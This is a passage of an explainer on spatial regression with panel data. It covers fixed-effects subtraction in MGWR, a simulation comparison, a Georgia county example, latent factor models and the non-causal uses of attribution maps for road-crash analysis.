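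Let $\alpha_i$ be everything about place $i$ that affects the outcome and stays constant. At time $t$, the outcome is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k(u_i,v_i)\,x_{k,it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Subtracting each place's own average over time gives

$$y_{it} - \bar y_i = \sum_k \beta_k(u_i,v_i)\,(x_{k,it} - \bar x_{k,i}) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar\varepsilon_i)$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ equals its own average, so it cancels out even if no one has measured it. The method then fits MGWR to these differences. Suppose the last tract in district B goes from eight intersections to ten while its sightlines stay the same. Crashes rise from 28 to 32, so the slope is 2, which is the correct value.

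Carlos Mendez's tutorial *MGWFER* repeats the paper's simulation on a smaller map, with 225 places and three periods. A hidden, permanent feature adds between 2 and 52 to the outcome and raises all four predictors. Two predictors have slopes that vary between about 1 and 2, one has a constant slope of 1.5, and the fourth has no effect.

| | MGWR on the pooled data | MGWR after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
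| Typical error, first slope | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with the true first slope | −0.46 | 0.82 |
| Typical error, predictor with no effect | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| R² | 0.989 | 0.890 |

The two R² values aren't comparable, because the second covers only changes within places. The first model has an R² of 0.989, but its mapped estimates of the first slope tend to be high where the true slope is low. The subtraction removes most of the error, although the predictor with no effect still appears significant in 23 of the 225 places.

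These conditions favour the method because the hidden feature never changes and random changes within places make up about 30 percent of each predictor's variance. The method would be much harder to apply to Florida, because intersections, road widths and compactness hardly change in two years. Subtraction removes a constant predictor along with the confounder, so the method can't estimate that predictor's effect. If a predictor changes only slightly, measurement error may account for much of the recorded change.

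Mendez also summarises the paper's real-data example, the share of graduates in Georgia's 159 counties. Ordinary MGWR found that higher poverty went with more graduates in many counties. After the subtraction, higher poverty went with fewer graduates, in line with earlier research. The range of the estimated place effects grew from about ±1.5 percentage points to ±20. Some of this growth is expected, because MGWR smooths its intercept over neighbouring counties, while the new method gives every county its own constant. That constant also includes the effects of permanent, measurable features, such as a large university.

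Tian's study of Chinese cities includes a simpler version of the same check, with one slope for all cities. Without any adjustment, a doubling of land revenue is associated with extra growth equal to 32 percent of a city's built-up area in 2002. The figure falls to 6 percent when the regression includes control variables and a separate constant for each city and each year. The attribution maps come from an XGBoost model without these constants, so they may still include much of the association that the regression removed.

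### Hidden features that change

Subtraction fails when the hidden feature changes together with the predictor. Suppose the tract in district B gains its two intersections as part of a redevelopment, and the new buildings block drivers' views. Crashes caused by poor sightlines rise from 12 to 18, so total crashes rise from 28 to 38, and the estimated slope is again 5 crashes per intersection.

Attributes assumed to be permanent are more likely to change over longer periods. Millimet and Bellemare (2025), in *On the (Mis) Use of the Fixed Effects Estimator*, show that these changes can considerably bias fixed effects estimates as researchers add periods. Additional years therefore reduce random error but make it less plausible that the attributes stayed constant.

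*A Latent Factor Panel Approach* draws on a more flexible model from economics, which replaces the constant $\alpha_i$ with a sum of shared trends:

$$\alpha_{it} = \sum_r \lambda_{ir}\, f_{rt}$$

Each trend $f_{rt}$ is common to all places, and $\lambda_{ir}$ is its strength in place $i$. A statewide rise in tourism that affects Miami more than the rural north would fit this form, but a redevelopment that affects only one tract would not fit it well.

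Li and Fotheringham's method also assumes that the slopes stay constant over time and that past outcomes don't influence the predictors. Road safety policy can easily violate the second assumption. For example, if intersection design is a predictor, a city might redesign its intersections in response to a year with many crashes.

### Uses that don't require a causal claim

Some decisions need only a good prediction. An ambulance service deciding where to station its vehicles needs to know where crashes are likely, but not whether intersections or sightlines cause them.

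Attribution maps are also useful for finding faults in a model. The high score for monitoring sites suggests that the Florida model uses them as a proxy for busy streets, so its predictions could go wrong if the state installed monitors on quiet roads. The strong location effect around Miami suggests where to look for missing variables, such as tourist traffic or the number of pedestrians. For this purpose, an explanation only has to describe the model accurately. Mohammadi and Aslansefat claim only this for Geo-SMILE, describing its coefficients as "not causal location effects".

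Maps can also help a city decide where to investigate. The slopes of 2 and 5 in the example would justify sending an engineer to both districts, where the difference in sightlines would be easy to see. To test a remedy, the city could select similar intersections, convert a random half to roundabouts and compare the two groups. It needs the unconverted group because places chosen for an unusually bad year tend to have fewer crashes the next year anyway. If the trial included some tracts with high GeoShapley contributions and some with low ones, it would also show whether roundabouts help most where the model attributes the most crashes to intersections.
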